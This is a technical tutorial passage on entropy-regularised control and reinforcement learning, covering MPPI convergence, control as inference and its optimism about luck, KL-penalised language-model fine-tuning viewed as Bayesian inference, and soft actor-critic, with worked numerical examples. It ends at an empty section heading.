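Suppose a car's current plan is to steer straight ahead, and the algorithm samples four plans. The table shows the first steering value of each.

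| First steering value | Plan cost | Weight, λ = 10 | Weight, λ = 1 | Weight, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 6 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| −0.2 | 4 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| 1.2 | 3 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| **New steering value** | | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| **Effective sample size** | | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The controller uses the same weights to average every later control in the plan. The effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, estimates how many equally weighted samples would be as informative. It falls quickly at low temperature because a plan whose cost is Δ higher than another's gets exp(Δ/λ) times less weight. *Finite-Sample Closed-Loop Stability of Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (Yoon and Kim, 2026) reports simulations in which the effective sample size averaged about 0.3% of the 500 samples, or one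 or two plans, and the controller still brought the system to its target. Reusing the shifted plan helps because the new samples start near a plan that was already good.

*Semi-global Convergence and Finite-Sample Error Bounds for Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (Fiedler and Borghi, 2026) describes the connection between MPPI and Kappen's theory as mostly heuristic. In MPPI, the user sets λ and Σ by hand, and the condition on noise and control cost no longer applies.

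The base policy also moves in MPPI, so the temperature limits each step but not the total distance from the starting plan. Each update is an exponential tilt of the current sampling distribution, so the implicit KL penalty applies to departures from the latest plan, whereas Kappen's corrected weights keep the uncontrolled system as a fixed base. Suppose there is one control u with cost h(u − u*)², and the samples have variance σ². Yoon and Kim's formulas imply that one exact update leaves a fraction λ/(λ + 2hσ²) of the distance to the optimum u*. With h, σ² and λ all equal to 1, that fraction is one third. A second update leaves one ninth, and further updates converge to u*. If the base were fixed at the starting plan, with the same λ, the average would stay two thirds of the way to u* however many updates were made.

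### Convergence and stability

MPPI was in wide use well before anyone could say much about when it converges. Fazlyab, Sharifi and Wang (2026), in *Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, show that the exact update, with infinitely many samples, is a gradient step on a smoothed cost:

F(μ) = −λ log E_{u∼N(μ,Σ)}[exp(−C(u)/λ)]

μ_new = μ − (Σ/λ)∇F(μ)

The matrix Σ/λ, called a preconditioner, scales the step in each direction. F has a gradient even where C jumps, because the Gaussian average smooths them. If the allowed plans fit in a region of diameter D and the sampling variance exceeds D²/12 in every direction, F is guaranteed to fall at every update. In one dimension, D²/12 is the variance of a uniform distribution over the whole region, so this condition requires very broad sampling.

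Wang and colleagues remove this requirement by treating the same update as expectation–maximization, a standard method for fitting models with hidden variables. The hidden variable is the plan, and the imagined observation is that the plan was "optimal", which has probability proportional to exp(−C(u)/λ). The first step computes the distribution of plans given that observation, which is the exponential tilt. The second step fits a new Gaussian to that distribution. If the covariance is fixed, this moves the center to the weighted average of the plans. Under mild conditions, each exact update lowers F however narrow the sampling is, unless the plan is already at a stationary point. The stationary point may be a poor local solution, and the guarantee holds only approximately with finitely many samples.

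Fazlyab and colleagues tested repeated updates on a simulated car crossing a cluttered area, with 1,024 sampled plans of 20 steps each. One update per action gave an average cost of 26.14 and took 16.8 seconds. Ten updates lowered the cost to 23.85 but took 47.8 seconds. Log-MPPI, a variant that samples from a different distribution, reached 24.3 in 17.1 seconds, achieving most of the improvement with almost no extra running time. These averages cover only three random seeds.

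A machine that replans repeatedly can go out of control even if each plan is good. Yoon and Kim study this problem for linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian disturbances, where the exact optimal controller is known. They split MPPI's error into a sampling error and a bias from the temperature λ. The sampling error shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the number of samples, while the bias vanishes only as λ approaches 0, even with infinitely many samples. If both are small enough, the expected distance from the target shrinks exponentially to a floor set by the disturbances and the remaining errors. This guarantee holds with high probability over a finite period.

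For a simple system with a position and a velocity, their formula required 153 samples. In tests, about 30 were enough, while 10 or 20 left the system unstable. The figure of 153 depends on a constant calibrated for this example, so it is not a general rule. The result still illustrates the trade-off in choosing the temperature λ, where a lower value reduces the bias but puts more of the weight on a few samples.

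In November 2026, Fiedler and Borghi proved convergence to the global optimum for a much broader class of costs, including ones with many local minima and sudden jumps. The proof mainly requires a single best plan whose cost is clearly below that of any plan far from it. For any distance r, there is a temperature low enough that the exact updates approach the best plan from any starting point within r of it. This temperature depends on r, so no single temperature works for every starting point.

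They illustrate this with a one-dimensional cost that has its best minimum at 0 and a worse one at 3. Starting from 4 with a sampling standard deviation of 0.35, the exact updates settled near 3 at all three temperatures tested. With a standard deviation of 1, the updates moved to the minimum near 0.

Fiedler and Borghi also give an upper bound on the number of samples a finite-sample version needs to succeed. For small errors ε, the bound grows like (1/ε)^d, where d is the number of controls in the plan. For a 20-step plan with one control per step, halving the error multiplies the bound by 2²⁰, or about a million. Fewer samples may be enough, and practitioners manage with about a thousand for plans of that length. Their success must depend on something the theorem leaves out, perhaps that a decent plan is enough when the controller replans at every step.

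### Two good routes around an obstacle

MPPI requires a single best plan, but often there isn't one. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right at equal cost. The exponential tilt gives both routes a high probability and the collision between them almost none. MPPI then averages the plans, which steers the car straight at the obstacle. If the costs are exactly equal, lowering λ helps only if chance differences between the samples break the tie.

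Kappen's controller also steers toward the middle when its targets are far away, but in that problem real noise will move the particle, and the controller accounts for its own later choices. MPPI averages complete plans without accounting for the option to choose later.

Wang and colleagues replaced the single Gaussian with a mixture of two, so that each could follow a different route. In a cluttered simulation with one update per action, the share of sampled plans that broke the constraints fell from 56% to 51%. With five updates per action, the two versions were about equal, at 46%. The benefit was clearer in a second test, where both versions at first favored passing on the right, but then the obstacle grew and the left became the better route. The mixture had kept some probability on the left and switched, while the single Gaussian kept to the right.

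## Treating control as probabilistic inference

The expectation–maximization account of MPPI relies on an imagined observation that a plan was "optimal". Levine's tutorial builds a general theory of control on observations of this kind. To plan, the designer writes down a probability model of states, actions and success, supposes that the agent succeeded at every step, and uses standard tools for probabilistic inference to work out which actions it probably took. Researchers call this approach control as inference, or "RL as inference".

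### Conditioning on success

Levine gives each time step t a binary optimality variable O_t, with

p(O_t = 1 | s_t, a_t) = exp(r(s_t, a_t))

A probability can't exceed 1, so every reward must be zero or negative. This is a mild restriction, because in episodes of fixed length, subtracting the highest possible reward from every reward doesn't change how policies compare. The temperature is 1 here, and dividing the rewards by λ gives the general case.

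Now suppose that O_t = 1 at all T steps, and that all actions are equally likely beforehand. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a trajectory τ is

p(τ | O_{1:T}) ∝ [ p(s_1) Π_t p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t) ] × exp(Σ_t r(s_t,a_t))

This is an exponential tilt of the distribution over whole trajectories produced by an agent that acts uniformly at random. If the dynamics are deterministic, the bracket is the same for all possible trajectories from a given starting state, so a trajectory with one more unit of total reward is e times as probable.

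To get a policy from this, the algorithm works backward from the last step. Let β_t(s,a) be the probability of success at every step from t onward, given state s and action a, and let β_t(s) be its average over the k actions. Then

β_t(s,a) = exp(r(s,a)) Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) β_{t+1}(s′)

These quantities are called backward messages. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each action is proportional to its message β_t(s,a). If we define Q(s,a) = log β_t(s,a) and V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a), leaving out a constant log k per step, then the policy is π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)). V is a soft value like the one in the one-step problem. With deterministic outcomes, Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′), which is the ordinary Bellman equation with a soft maximum in place of the usual one.

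Assuming a uniform base policy loses no generality, because adding log p(a|s) to the reward is equivalent to using p as the base policy. This addition turns the entropy bonus into a KL penalty.

### Optimism about luck

When outcomes are random, the same messages give

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) exp(V(s′))

Because the average is over exponentials, one very good outcome can outweigh many bad ones. Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action with a reward of 2 and a gamble that gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. The gamble's expected reward is 0.1, but its score is log(0.01·e¹⁰ + 0.99) ≈ 5.4, so the agent gambles 97% of the time.

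The calculation applies Bayes' rule correctly. Subtracting 10 from every reward makes the probabilities valid. Success then has probability 1 after a win, about 0.0003 after the safe action, and even less after a loss. Averaged over wins and losses, success is about 30 times as likely after gambling as after playing safe. Anyone who learns that success occurred should therefore conclude that the agent probably gambled, but this is not a reason to gamble.

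Conditioning on success also raises the chance of winning the gamble itself from 1% to 99.6%. Levine explains that the agent in effect assumes it can alter the world's dynamics in exchange for a penalty. KL control makes the same assumption in the drone example, where the drone can get a favorable gust by accepting a penalty.

A lower temperature makes the problem worse. The gamble's score is λ log(0.01·e^(10/λ) + 0.99), which approaches 10 as λ approaches 0. The safe action scores higher only if λ is above about 1.9. When outcomes are random, the low-temperature limit of exact inference therefore selects the action with the best possible outcome, however unlikely, rather than the one with the highest expected reward.

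### The variational repair

Levine's repair uses variational inference, which approximates a distribution by the closest member of a simpler family. Here the family contains only trajectory distributions in which the world keeps its true probabilities and the policy alone can vary:

q(τ) = p(s_1) Π_t p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t) π(a_t|s_t)

The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). For any such q, therefore,

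log p(O_{1:T}) = log E_q[ p(O_{1:T}, τ)/q(τ) ] ≥ E_q[ log p(O_{1:T}, τ) − log q(τ) ]

The left side is the log probability of the evidence, which gives the right side its name, the evidence lower bound. The transition probabilities appear in both p and q, so they cancel. Apart from a constant, the bound is

Σ_t E_q[ r(s_t,a_t) − log π(a_t|s_t) ]

This is expected reward plus an entropy bonus at every step, which is the maximum entropy objective. Working backward and solving a one-step problem at each stage gives

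Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)  
V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a)

The agent now averages over the world's randomness before exponentiating, as in Bušić and Meyn's correction to KL control. The gamble's score falls to its true average:

| | Exact conditioning | Dynamics held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the safe action | 2 | 2 |
| Score of the gamble | 5.40 | 0.10 |
| Probability of gambling | 0.97 | 0.13 |
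| Assumed chance that a gamble wins | 0.996 | 0.01 |
| True average reward | 0.16 | 1.75 |

The gap between the two sides of the bound is the KL divergence of q from the exact posterior. In this example the log evidence is 4.74 and the best bound is 1.45, so even the best permitted distribution is 3.29 nats away. Statisticians normally want this gap to be small, but closing it here would mean changing the gamble's odds, which the agent can't do. The fix therefore depends on the fact that the agent chooses its actions but not the gamble's outcome, which the probability model doesn't contain. Levine concedes that this departure from the standard framework is "a bit unsatisfying".

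### Which kind of inference is planning?

Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, conclude that planning under random outcomes matches none of the standard types of inference. They write each type as maximizing the same expected log probability plus an entropy term, and show that only the entropy term differs. Marginal inference, which sums over all possibilities, includes the entropy of both actions and outcomes. Planning includes only the entropy of outcomes given actions, because the agent chooses its actions.

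A small example shows the difference. A fair coin lands, the agent sees it, and it earns 1 for naming the side correctly. The agent can always earn 1. With λ = 1, the formulas of Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues give these values:

| Type of inference | Treatment of actions and outcomes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum a posteriori (MAP) | Finds the single most probable trajectory | 0.31 |
| Marginal MAP | Fixes all actions in advance, averages over outcomes | 0.62 |
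| Planning | Chooses each action after seeing the state | 1.00 |
| Marginal | Sums over all actions and outcomes | 1.31 |

Marginal MAP undervalues the game because the actions it chooses can't depend on how the coin lands. If outcomes are deterministic, this restriction doesn't matter, and the first three types agree.

Planning inference alone does not remove optimism. Its general objective is the earlier risk-sensitive one with rewards in place of costs, (1/κ) log E[exp(κ × total reward)]. At κ = 1 the gamble still has a value of 5.4, so the agent takes it. The objective becomes expected reward only as κ approaches 0, where the problem becomes a linear program.

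Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues also developed value belief propagation, an approximate algorithm for problems whose states have many components. They compared it with other types of inference on 5,000 small random problems. It beat exact versions of the other types when outcomes were highly random, but exact MAP and marginal MAP did better when outcomes were nearly deterministic. In another test, the agent could give up some reward to reduce how much it had to react to events. A planner based on marginal MAP did this and earned 0.33, while value belief propagation reacted to events and earned 1.

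*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) instead treats the whole policy as the unknown to be inferred. It gives each deterministic policy a weight of exp(expected return), then draws a policy at random in proportion to these weights. The method is not optimistic because it averages over chance outcomes before taking the exponential. In the gamble example, it gambles 13% of the time, exactly as often as the maximum entropy policy.

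Inference over policies and maximum entropy reinforcement learning can differ when the agent returns to a state. In Tolpin's example, one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The other gives no reward and is equally likely to end the episode or leave the agent in the same state. Inference over policies takes the rewarded action with probability 0.73, and the maximum entropy policy takes it with probability 0.55. A policy drawn by Tolpin's method makes the same choice on every visit, whereas the maximum entropy agent chooses again each time and receives another entropy bonus, which makes the unrewarded action more attractive.

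The approximation can also reintroduce optimism. Tolpin's algorithm simulates ten policies side by side and favors those that earn more. On a slippery grid with a swamp that incurs a penalty beside the route to the goal, the safer first move was to step away from the swamp. The algorithm mostly recommended that move when all the simulated policies experienced the same slips, but often recommended the shortest route when each had its own slips, most likely because it favored policies that had earned more through luck.

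### Uncertainty about the environment

So far we have assumed that the agent knows the rewards and transition probabilities, but a reinforcement learning agent has to learn them. In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) argue that the standard inference method handles this badly. It replaces each unknown reward with the agent's current average estimate and ignores how uncertain that estimate is. The resulting "posterior" over actions may not resemble the probability, given the data so far, that each action is the best one.

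Their example has N actions, none of which affects later rounds. The first action always gives a reward of 1. The second always gives 2 or always gives −2, and the agent considers these equally likely. The others give 0.999. A sensible agent that will play many rounds tries the second action once, after which it knows which action is best. Regret is the shortfall from the best possible total reward. If the second action is bad, the agent gets −2 instead of 1 on that trial, a regret of 3. If it is good, the regret is zero, so the expected regret is 1.5.

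Soft Q-learning, a leading algorithm based on the inference recipe, accounts for the second action only through its average reward, which is 0. With ten actions, it tries that action about once in 25 rounds at λ = 1 and about once in 200,000 at λ = 0.1. Adding more mediocre actions makes it try the second action even less often. O'Donoghue and colleagues found that regret grew in proportion to the number of actions, N, even at the best temperature, which is the limit where choice becomes purely random. An entropy bonus makes the agent try actions at random but doesn't direct it to the action it would learn most from.

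Their remedy is K-learning, which O'Donoghue had introduced in 2018. It scores an action by λ log E[exp(Q/λ)], averaging over the agent's beliefs about the action's true value Q. At λ = 1 the unknown action scores log(½e² + ½e⁻²) ≈ 1.33, compared with 1 for the certain action. With ten actions, the agent now tries the unknown one 13% of the time at λ = 1 and 99.9% of the time at λ = 0.1. In larger problems, K-learning uses a simpler upper bound on this score. It adds to each reward a bonus that shrinks as the number of visits grows, and adjusts the temperature on a schedule.

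K-learning is thus optimistic about what the agent does not know, whereas Levine's correction removes the same optimism about chance outcomes. Treating the two differently makes sense because trying the unknown action once reveals whether it is good, but repeating a gamble with known odds does not improve them.

Thompson sampling is an older method that draws one environment from the agent's beliefs and acts optimally for it. On the ten-action type of problem, its expected regret is 2 and K-learning's is at most 2.2, regardless of N. Further tests used DeepSea, a grid in which the agent finds the only positive reward by moving right at every step, with a small penalty each time. Thompson sampling and K-learning coped well with larger grids, both with tables of values and with small neural networks, but soft Q-learning did not.

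O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that algorithms derived from the inference approach are easy to implement and often perform very well when exploration is not the main difficulty. Their criticism does not affect the derivation for a known environment, but it refutes the suggestion that the derivation by itself supplies a good exploration strategy.

*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) still infers optimality, but the quantity it infers is the probability, given the agent's beliefs, that the optimal policy visits a given state and takes a given action there. An agent might face a chain of states whose far end gives a reward of either 1 or −1, with equal probability. Each move carries a tiny penalty, and the agent can leave at any point without penalty. The average reward at the end is 0, so soft Q-learning leaves with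 a probability of about one half at every state. If the end is 20 moves away, soft Q-learning reaches it about once in a million episodes.

An agent can have correct beliefs about each action separately and still not solve the problem. At every state, leaving is optimal with probability one half, so an agent that matches these probabilities also gives up early. But moving a few steps and then leaving is never optimal, so an agent that has started along the chain should reason as if the end is good and continue. An agent that conditions on this reaches the end within two episodes on average.

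Computing the required probabilities exactly is usually infeasible, so Tarbouriech and colleagues approximate them with a method they call VAPOR. When the agent knows the dynamics but not the rewards, VAPOR chooses visit probabilities d(s,a) at each step to maximize the sum of

d(s,a) [ r̄(s,a) + σ(s,a) √(−2 log d(s,a)) ]

where r̄ is the estimated reward and σ measures the uncertainty about it. The second term combines optimism with a form of entropy bonus, but the bonus applies only where the agent is uncertain, and it disappears as σ approaches 0. VAPOR reaches the end of the chain in the first episode. Its regret, averaged over the agent's prior beliefs, grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, apart from logarithmic factors. The best known guarantees for Thompson sampling and K-learning are the same.

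A simpler version for large problems drops the entropy of state visits and keeps an uncertainty-weighted entropy of the policy. On 57 Atari games, it needed about half as much experience as an ordinary learning agent to match that agent's peak score, and about two thirds as much as the same agent with a fixed entropy bonus.

Active inference, a theory of perception and action from neuroscience, also treats control as inference, and it gives the agent an explicit reason to learn. The agent minimizes the expected free energy of its plan. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, use a form in which, apart from constants, this is

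−(expected reward) − (expected information gain about the model)

The reward r defines a preferred distribution over observations y, proportional to exp(r(y)). Information gain measures how much the agent expects a plan to reduce its uncertainty about how the world works. There is no separate bonus for random behavior. Nuijten and de Vries also fix the transition probabilities to those of the agent's model, because otherwise planning would treat favorable outcomes as more likely than the model predicts.

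They tested the agent on four control problems that give no useful reward signal until the system gets near its goal. The table shows the percentage of time the system spent in the goal region during the tenth episode, averaged over ten runs. The tuned baseline is PETS, a planner that uses a learned model, with an added exploration bonus whose weight the researchers chose separately for each problem.

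| Problem | Full agent | Without information gain | Tuned baseline | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 75 | 0 | 27 | 3 |
| Mountain car | 38 | 0 | 33 | 32 |
| Acrobot | 21 | 0 | 13 | 3 |
| Cart-pole | 89 | 89 | 42 | 5 |

Comparing the agent with and without information gain is the most informative test, since everything else stays the same. On cart-pole, information gain made no difference because random movement often found the goal without it. The mountain car result is weak evidence because a random policy did almost as well. All four problems are small, and the agent knew the reward function in advance.

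Active inference still requires choosing how much weight to give exploration relative to reward. Nuijten and de Vries show that dividing the reward by a temperature is equivalent to multiplying the information gain by that temperature. The same temperature worked on all four of their problems, but they expect the right balance to change on larger problems.

### Fine-tuning as a Bayesian update

The inference view applies more literally to language models, because they are already probability distributions. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the original model p as a prior over texts. The factor exp(r/λ) acts as the likelihood of evidence that the text is good, and the tilted policy is the posterior. By Dymetman's identity, a policy's free energy is below the maximum by λ times the policy's divergence from this posterior.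 KL-penalized training is therefore variational inference, a search for the network closest to the posterior.

As with KL control, optimism about luck is not a concern when the model only writes text. It could reappear if the reward depended on a user's reply or web search results, and the designer conditioned on those as well.

Korbak and colleagues use this view to explain the purpose of the KL penalty. Even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, training on reward alone pushes a model to put all its probability on the highest-scoring texts, a failure they call distribution collapse. They also point to generative distributional control, which fits a model to a target distribution using a different divergence and is not equivalent to reward maximization. It achieves results comparable to KL-penalized training, while reward maximization without a penalty degenerates. They attribute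 the success of KL-penalized training to matching a target distribution rather than to maximizing reward.

The Bayesian view also separates the choice of target distribution from the method of reaching it. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot that never swears but otherwise behaves as before. The target distribution gives texts with swear words probability zero and keeps the relative probabilities of all other texts. The developer can sample from it without training, by discarding each text that contains a swear word and generating another. If the chatbot performs poorly, the developer can check separately whether the target was wrong and whether the approximation was poor.

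One objection is that users often want the single best answer. Someone who asks for a translation has no use for a random draw from the acceptable ones. If a user does want ten different ideas, designers could reward variety directly, and there is no particular reason for the right amount to match that of the original training text. On this view, collapse onto the best answer is a success, and the reward is at fault if the model collapses onto a bad one.

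Korbak and colleagues concede part of this for tasks such as translation and summarization, but answer that a full distribution lets developers measure the model's uncertainty and that the single most probable output is often poor. Methods that compare many samples and then choose one often do better. These are good reasons to keep a distribution inside the system, but the system could still give the user one answer selected from it. A stronger reason to stay near the original model, separate from the value of diversity, is that the reward may be wrong.

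Calling exp(r/λ) "evidence" also doesn't determine how strong the evidence should be. Bayes' rule can't supply λ, because no one observed an event with that likelihood. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on how to set such parameters. It also doesn't explain why expected reward has been observed to rise roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the original model in this kind of training.

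This difficulty disappears when the evidence is a real event. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, train models that write out their reasoning before answering. The hidden variable z is the reasoning, and the evidence is that the final answer to question x is correct. For any distribution q over reasoning,

log P(correct | x) ≥ E_q[ log P(correct | x, z) ] − KL( q(z) ‖ π(z|x) )

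This has the same form as Levine's bound, with the log probability of a correct answer in place of the reward and no temperature to choose. Zhou and colleagues give q a hint containing a correct answer, so that it generates reasoning likely to lead to that answer, and then train the model on this reasoning. Conditioning on success is harmless here because all the randomness comes from the model being trained. The method improved on strong baselines across tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The same analysis showed that common training methods that reward only correct answers implicitly weight each question by the model's current accuracy on it, which biases them toward questions the model already tends to answer correctly.

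## Soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic

Levine's equations give the policy that maximizes reward plus entropy when the agent knows how its actions change the world. Soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic learn such a policy from experience, using neural networks to represent the values and the policy. Researchers have used them mostly to train simulated and real robots. The objective of maximizing reward plus entropy came from an attempt to explain human choices.

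### Explaining taxi routes

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) tries to infer what drivers care about from the routes they take. The answer is not unique, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every route optimal. Drivers are also inconsistent, so there may be no useful reward that makes all their routes optimal.

Ziebart and colleagues describe each route by a list of features f, such as miles of highway and number of left turns, and give it a total reward of θ·f. They look for a distribution over routes whose average features match those of the drivers. Many distributions do, so they choose the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preference that the data don't require. It is

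P(route) ∝ exp(θ·f)

The algorithm fits the weights θ by raising the weight of any feature that is more common in the drivers' routes than in the model's, and lowering the weight of any that is less common.

The data came from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The maximum entropy model's most likely route matched at least 90% of the actual route's length on 53.0% of the 7,403 test trips. The figure was 43.1% for predicting the fastest route and 50.4% for a model that applied a softmax to ordinary, non-soft values at each intersection. The maximum entropy model also gave the drivers' actual routes about 2.9 times as much probability as the softmax model did, by geometric average.

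The two models differ, for example, when three equally good routes lead from A to B, where one has its own road out of A and the other two share a road before they split. The rival model gives each road out of A a probability of 50%, so the two routes that share a road get 25% each. The maximum entropy model gives every route a probability of one third, so it takes the shared road two thirds of the time. It can only do this one step at a time if the value of each road depends on how many good routes lie beyond it.

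When outcomes are random, Ziebart and colleagues used the same backward recursion as Levine's exact inference, which gives too much weight to lucky outcomes. They presented it as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behavior, which is reasonable for a road network. *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2009) extended the approach to random dynamics.

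### The soft Bellman equation

With a temperature λ and a discount factor γ, Levine's equations become the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)  
V(s) = λ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

and the optimal policy is π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ). Under this policy, V(s) equals the expected Q-value plus λ times the policy's entropy in s. In the taxi example, the shared road is worth λ log 2 more than the other road, and this exactly doubles its probability.

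A backup computes the right-hand side of the equation from the current estimates. Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 and leads to state X with probability 0.8 or state Y with probability 0.2. Each state has two actions, with estimated Q-values of 4 and 3 in X and 1 for both in Y. Let γ = 0.9.

| | Ordinary maximum | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V(X) | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.31 |
| V(Y) | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.69 |
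| New Q-value, 1 + 0.9 × [0.8 V(X) + 0.2 V(Y)] | 4.06 | 4.07 | 4.41 |

*Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) proves that repeated backups converge to a single solution. Suppose two sets of estimates, Q₁ and Q₂, differ by at most ε for any state and action. Then exp(Q₁/λ) is at most exp(ε/λ) times exp(Q₂/λ) for every action, so V₁ is at most V₂ + ε. The same argument with the roles reversed shows that V₂ is at most V₁ + ε. The backup averages these values over next states, which cannot increase the largest gap, and then multiplies by γ. The new estimates therefore differ by at most γε, which makes the backup a contraction. With γ = 0.9, the largest error falls by at least a tenth in every round.

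### Soft Q-learning and the sampling problem

A robot's action is usually a list of continuous numbers, such as the torque at each joint. The sum in the soft value then becomes an integral, which is generally impossible to compute exactly when Q is a neural network. Soft Q-learning, the algorithm that Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2017, estimates the integral by sampling actions from a convenient distribution q:

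V(s) = λ log E_{a∼q}[ exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / q(a) ]

Choosing an action is harder because the agent must sample from a density proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ), which may have several separate peaks. The network can compute Q(s,a) for any given action, but it doesn't provide a way to sample from this density. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard sampling method, is too slow for a robot that must act immediately.

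Soft Q-learning therefore trains a second network that turns random noise into an action in a single pass. During training, this sampler produces a set of actions, 32 in most of the experiments. The algorithm moves each action toward higher Q-values, pushes nearby actions apart, and trains the sampler to produce the adjusted actions. This repulsion keeps the actions diverse, as the entropy bonus requires. Without it, the sampler would learn to produce only the best action, and soft Q-learning would closely resemble DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an earlier algorithm that learns one action per state.

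Haarnoja and colleagues compared soft Q-learning with DDPG on tasks with several promising options. In one, a simulated snake earned reward for swimming either forward or backward, with a larger reward beyond a finish line ahead. Every soft Q-learning run ended up swimming forward, compared with 80% of DDPG runs. Another task was a maze with two passages that looked identical at first, but one was blocked. Every soft Q-learning run found the open passage, compared with 60% of DDPG runs.

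These tasks suit an entropy bonus because the options look equally good until the agent has tried them. The bonus helps much less when the right option looks slightly worse at first, as in the DeepSea grid, where O'Donoghue and colleagues found that soft Q-learning did poorly.

The diverse policies were also a useful starting point for further training. Haarnoja and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to run in any direction, then fine-tuned it to run down hallways. It learned faster than a DDPG agent trained from scratch. A DDPG policy trained on the same first task had settled on one arbitrary direction and made a poor starting point.

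### Why each step of soft policy iteration helps

Soft Q-learning depends on how well its sampler matches the target density. In *Soft Actor-Critic*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) reported that earlier maximum entropy methods generally did no better than DDPG when learning from scratch. Their alternative, soft actor-critic, starts from soft policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating the current policy and improving it.

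For a fixed policy π, the evaluation step solves

Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V^π(s′)  
V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [ Q^π(s,a) − λ log π(a|s) ]

In each state, the improvement step chooses, from a convenient class such as Gaussian distributions, the policy with the smallest KL divergence from exp(Q^π/λ)/Z. By Dymetman's identity, this is the policy in the class that maximizes the expected Q^π plus λ times the entropy. The old policy belongs to the class, so the new one can't score lower on this measure. In state X above, with λ = 1, a policy that chooses evenly between the actions with Q-values of 4 and 3 scores 3.50 + 0.69 = 4.19. The improved policy chooses the better action 73% of the time and scores 4.31.

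This shows that using the new policy for one step and then returning to the old one can't hurt. The same inequality holds in whatever state the agent reaches next, so using the new policy for a second step can't hurt either. Repeating the argument for every later step shows that following the new policy permanently is at least as good as following the old one, whatever the starting state and first action. The values therefore never fall from one round to the next. They are also bounded above, so they converge, and Haarnoja and colleagues prove that they converge to the values of the best policy in the class.

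The proof requires a finite set of actions, exact evaluation and a separate optimization in each state. Soft actor-critic instead uses a neural network that shares its weights between states, and it takes small, noisy steps, so the theorem motivates the algorithm but doesn't guarantee that it converges.

### The soft actor-critic algorithm

The actor is a network that represents the policy, and the critics are networks that estimate its Q-values. The original version had a third kind of network for V. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, removed it and made the temperature adjust itself. In outline, with the settings of the original version, the algorithm repeats these steps:

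1. Sample an action from the actor, carry it out, and store (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer that holds up to a million past steps.
2. Draw 256 stored steps at random, and sample a fresh action a′ from the current actor for each s′.
3. Move both critics toward the target r + γ[ min(Q̄₁, Q̄₂)(s′,a′) − λ log π(a′|s′) ], where Q̄₁ and Q̄₂ are slowly changing copies of the critics.
4. Adjust the actor to increase the average of min(Q₁, Q₂)(s,a) − λ log π(a|s) over its own actions.
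5. Raise λ if the policy's entropy is below a chosen target, and lower it if the entropy is above.
6. Move each copied critic 0.5% of the way toward the current one.

The replay buffer lets the algorithm learn from the same experience many times. Old data remain useful because the target depends only on the recorded result of an action and an estimate of what the current policy would do next. Some popular alternatives, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), need new data for nearly every update.

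The two critics protect against overestimation. Any critic makes errors, and an actor trained to find highly rated actions will find those the critic overrates. This is a small version of the proxy reward problem. Two separately trained critics are less likely to overrate the same action, so taking the lower estimate reduces overestimation. The idea came from TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), which improves on DDPG and has no entropy bonus.

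The actor computes its action as a = tanh(μ(s) + σ(s)ε), where the network outputs μ and σ, and ε is Gaussian noise. This reparameterization makes the action a smooth function of the network's weights for any given noise, so the algorithm can use the critic's gradient to calculate how changing the weights would affect the estimated value. The tanh keeps every component of the action between −1 and 1.

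In the original version of soft actor-critic, researchers had to tune the reward scale for each task, which has the same effect as tuning 1/λ. They used a scale of 5 for four tasks, 10 for one simulated humanoid and 20 for another. If rewards were too small, the policy stayed almost uniform and made little use of them. The policy learned quickly at first when rewards were too large, but it soon became nearly deterministic and settled on poor behavior.

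Automatic tuning removes most of this work by fixing a target entropy instead of the temperature. The algorithm adjusts λ in small steps to lower λ(H − H_target), where H is the policy's current entropy averaged over visited states. The entropy of continuous actions can be negative because it depends on probability densities, which can exceed 1. A target of −0.5 nats per action component corresponds to a uniform choice over about 30% of the allowed range.

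### How much of the gain came from entropy

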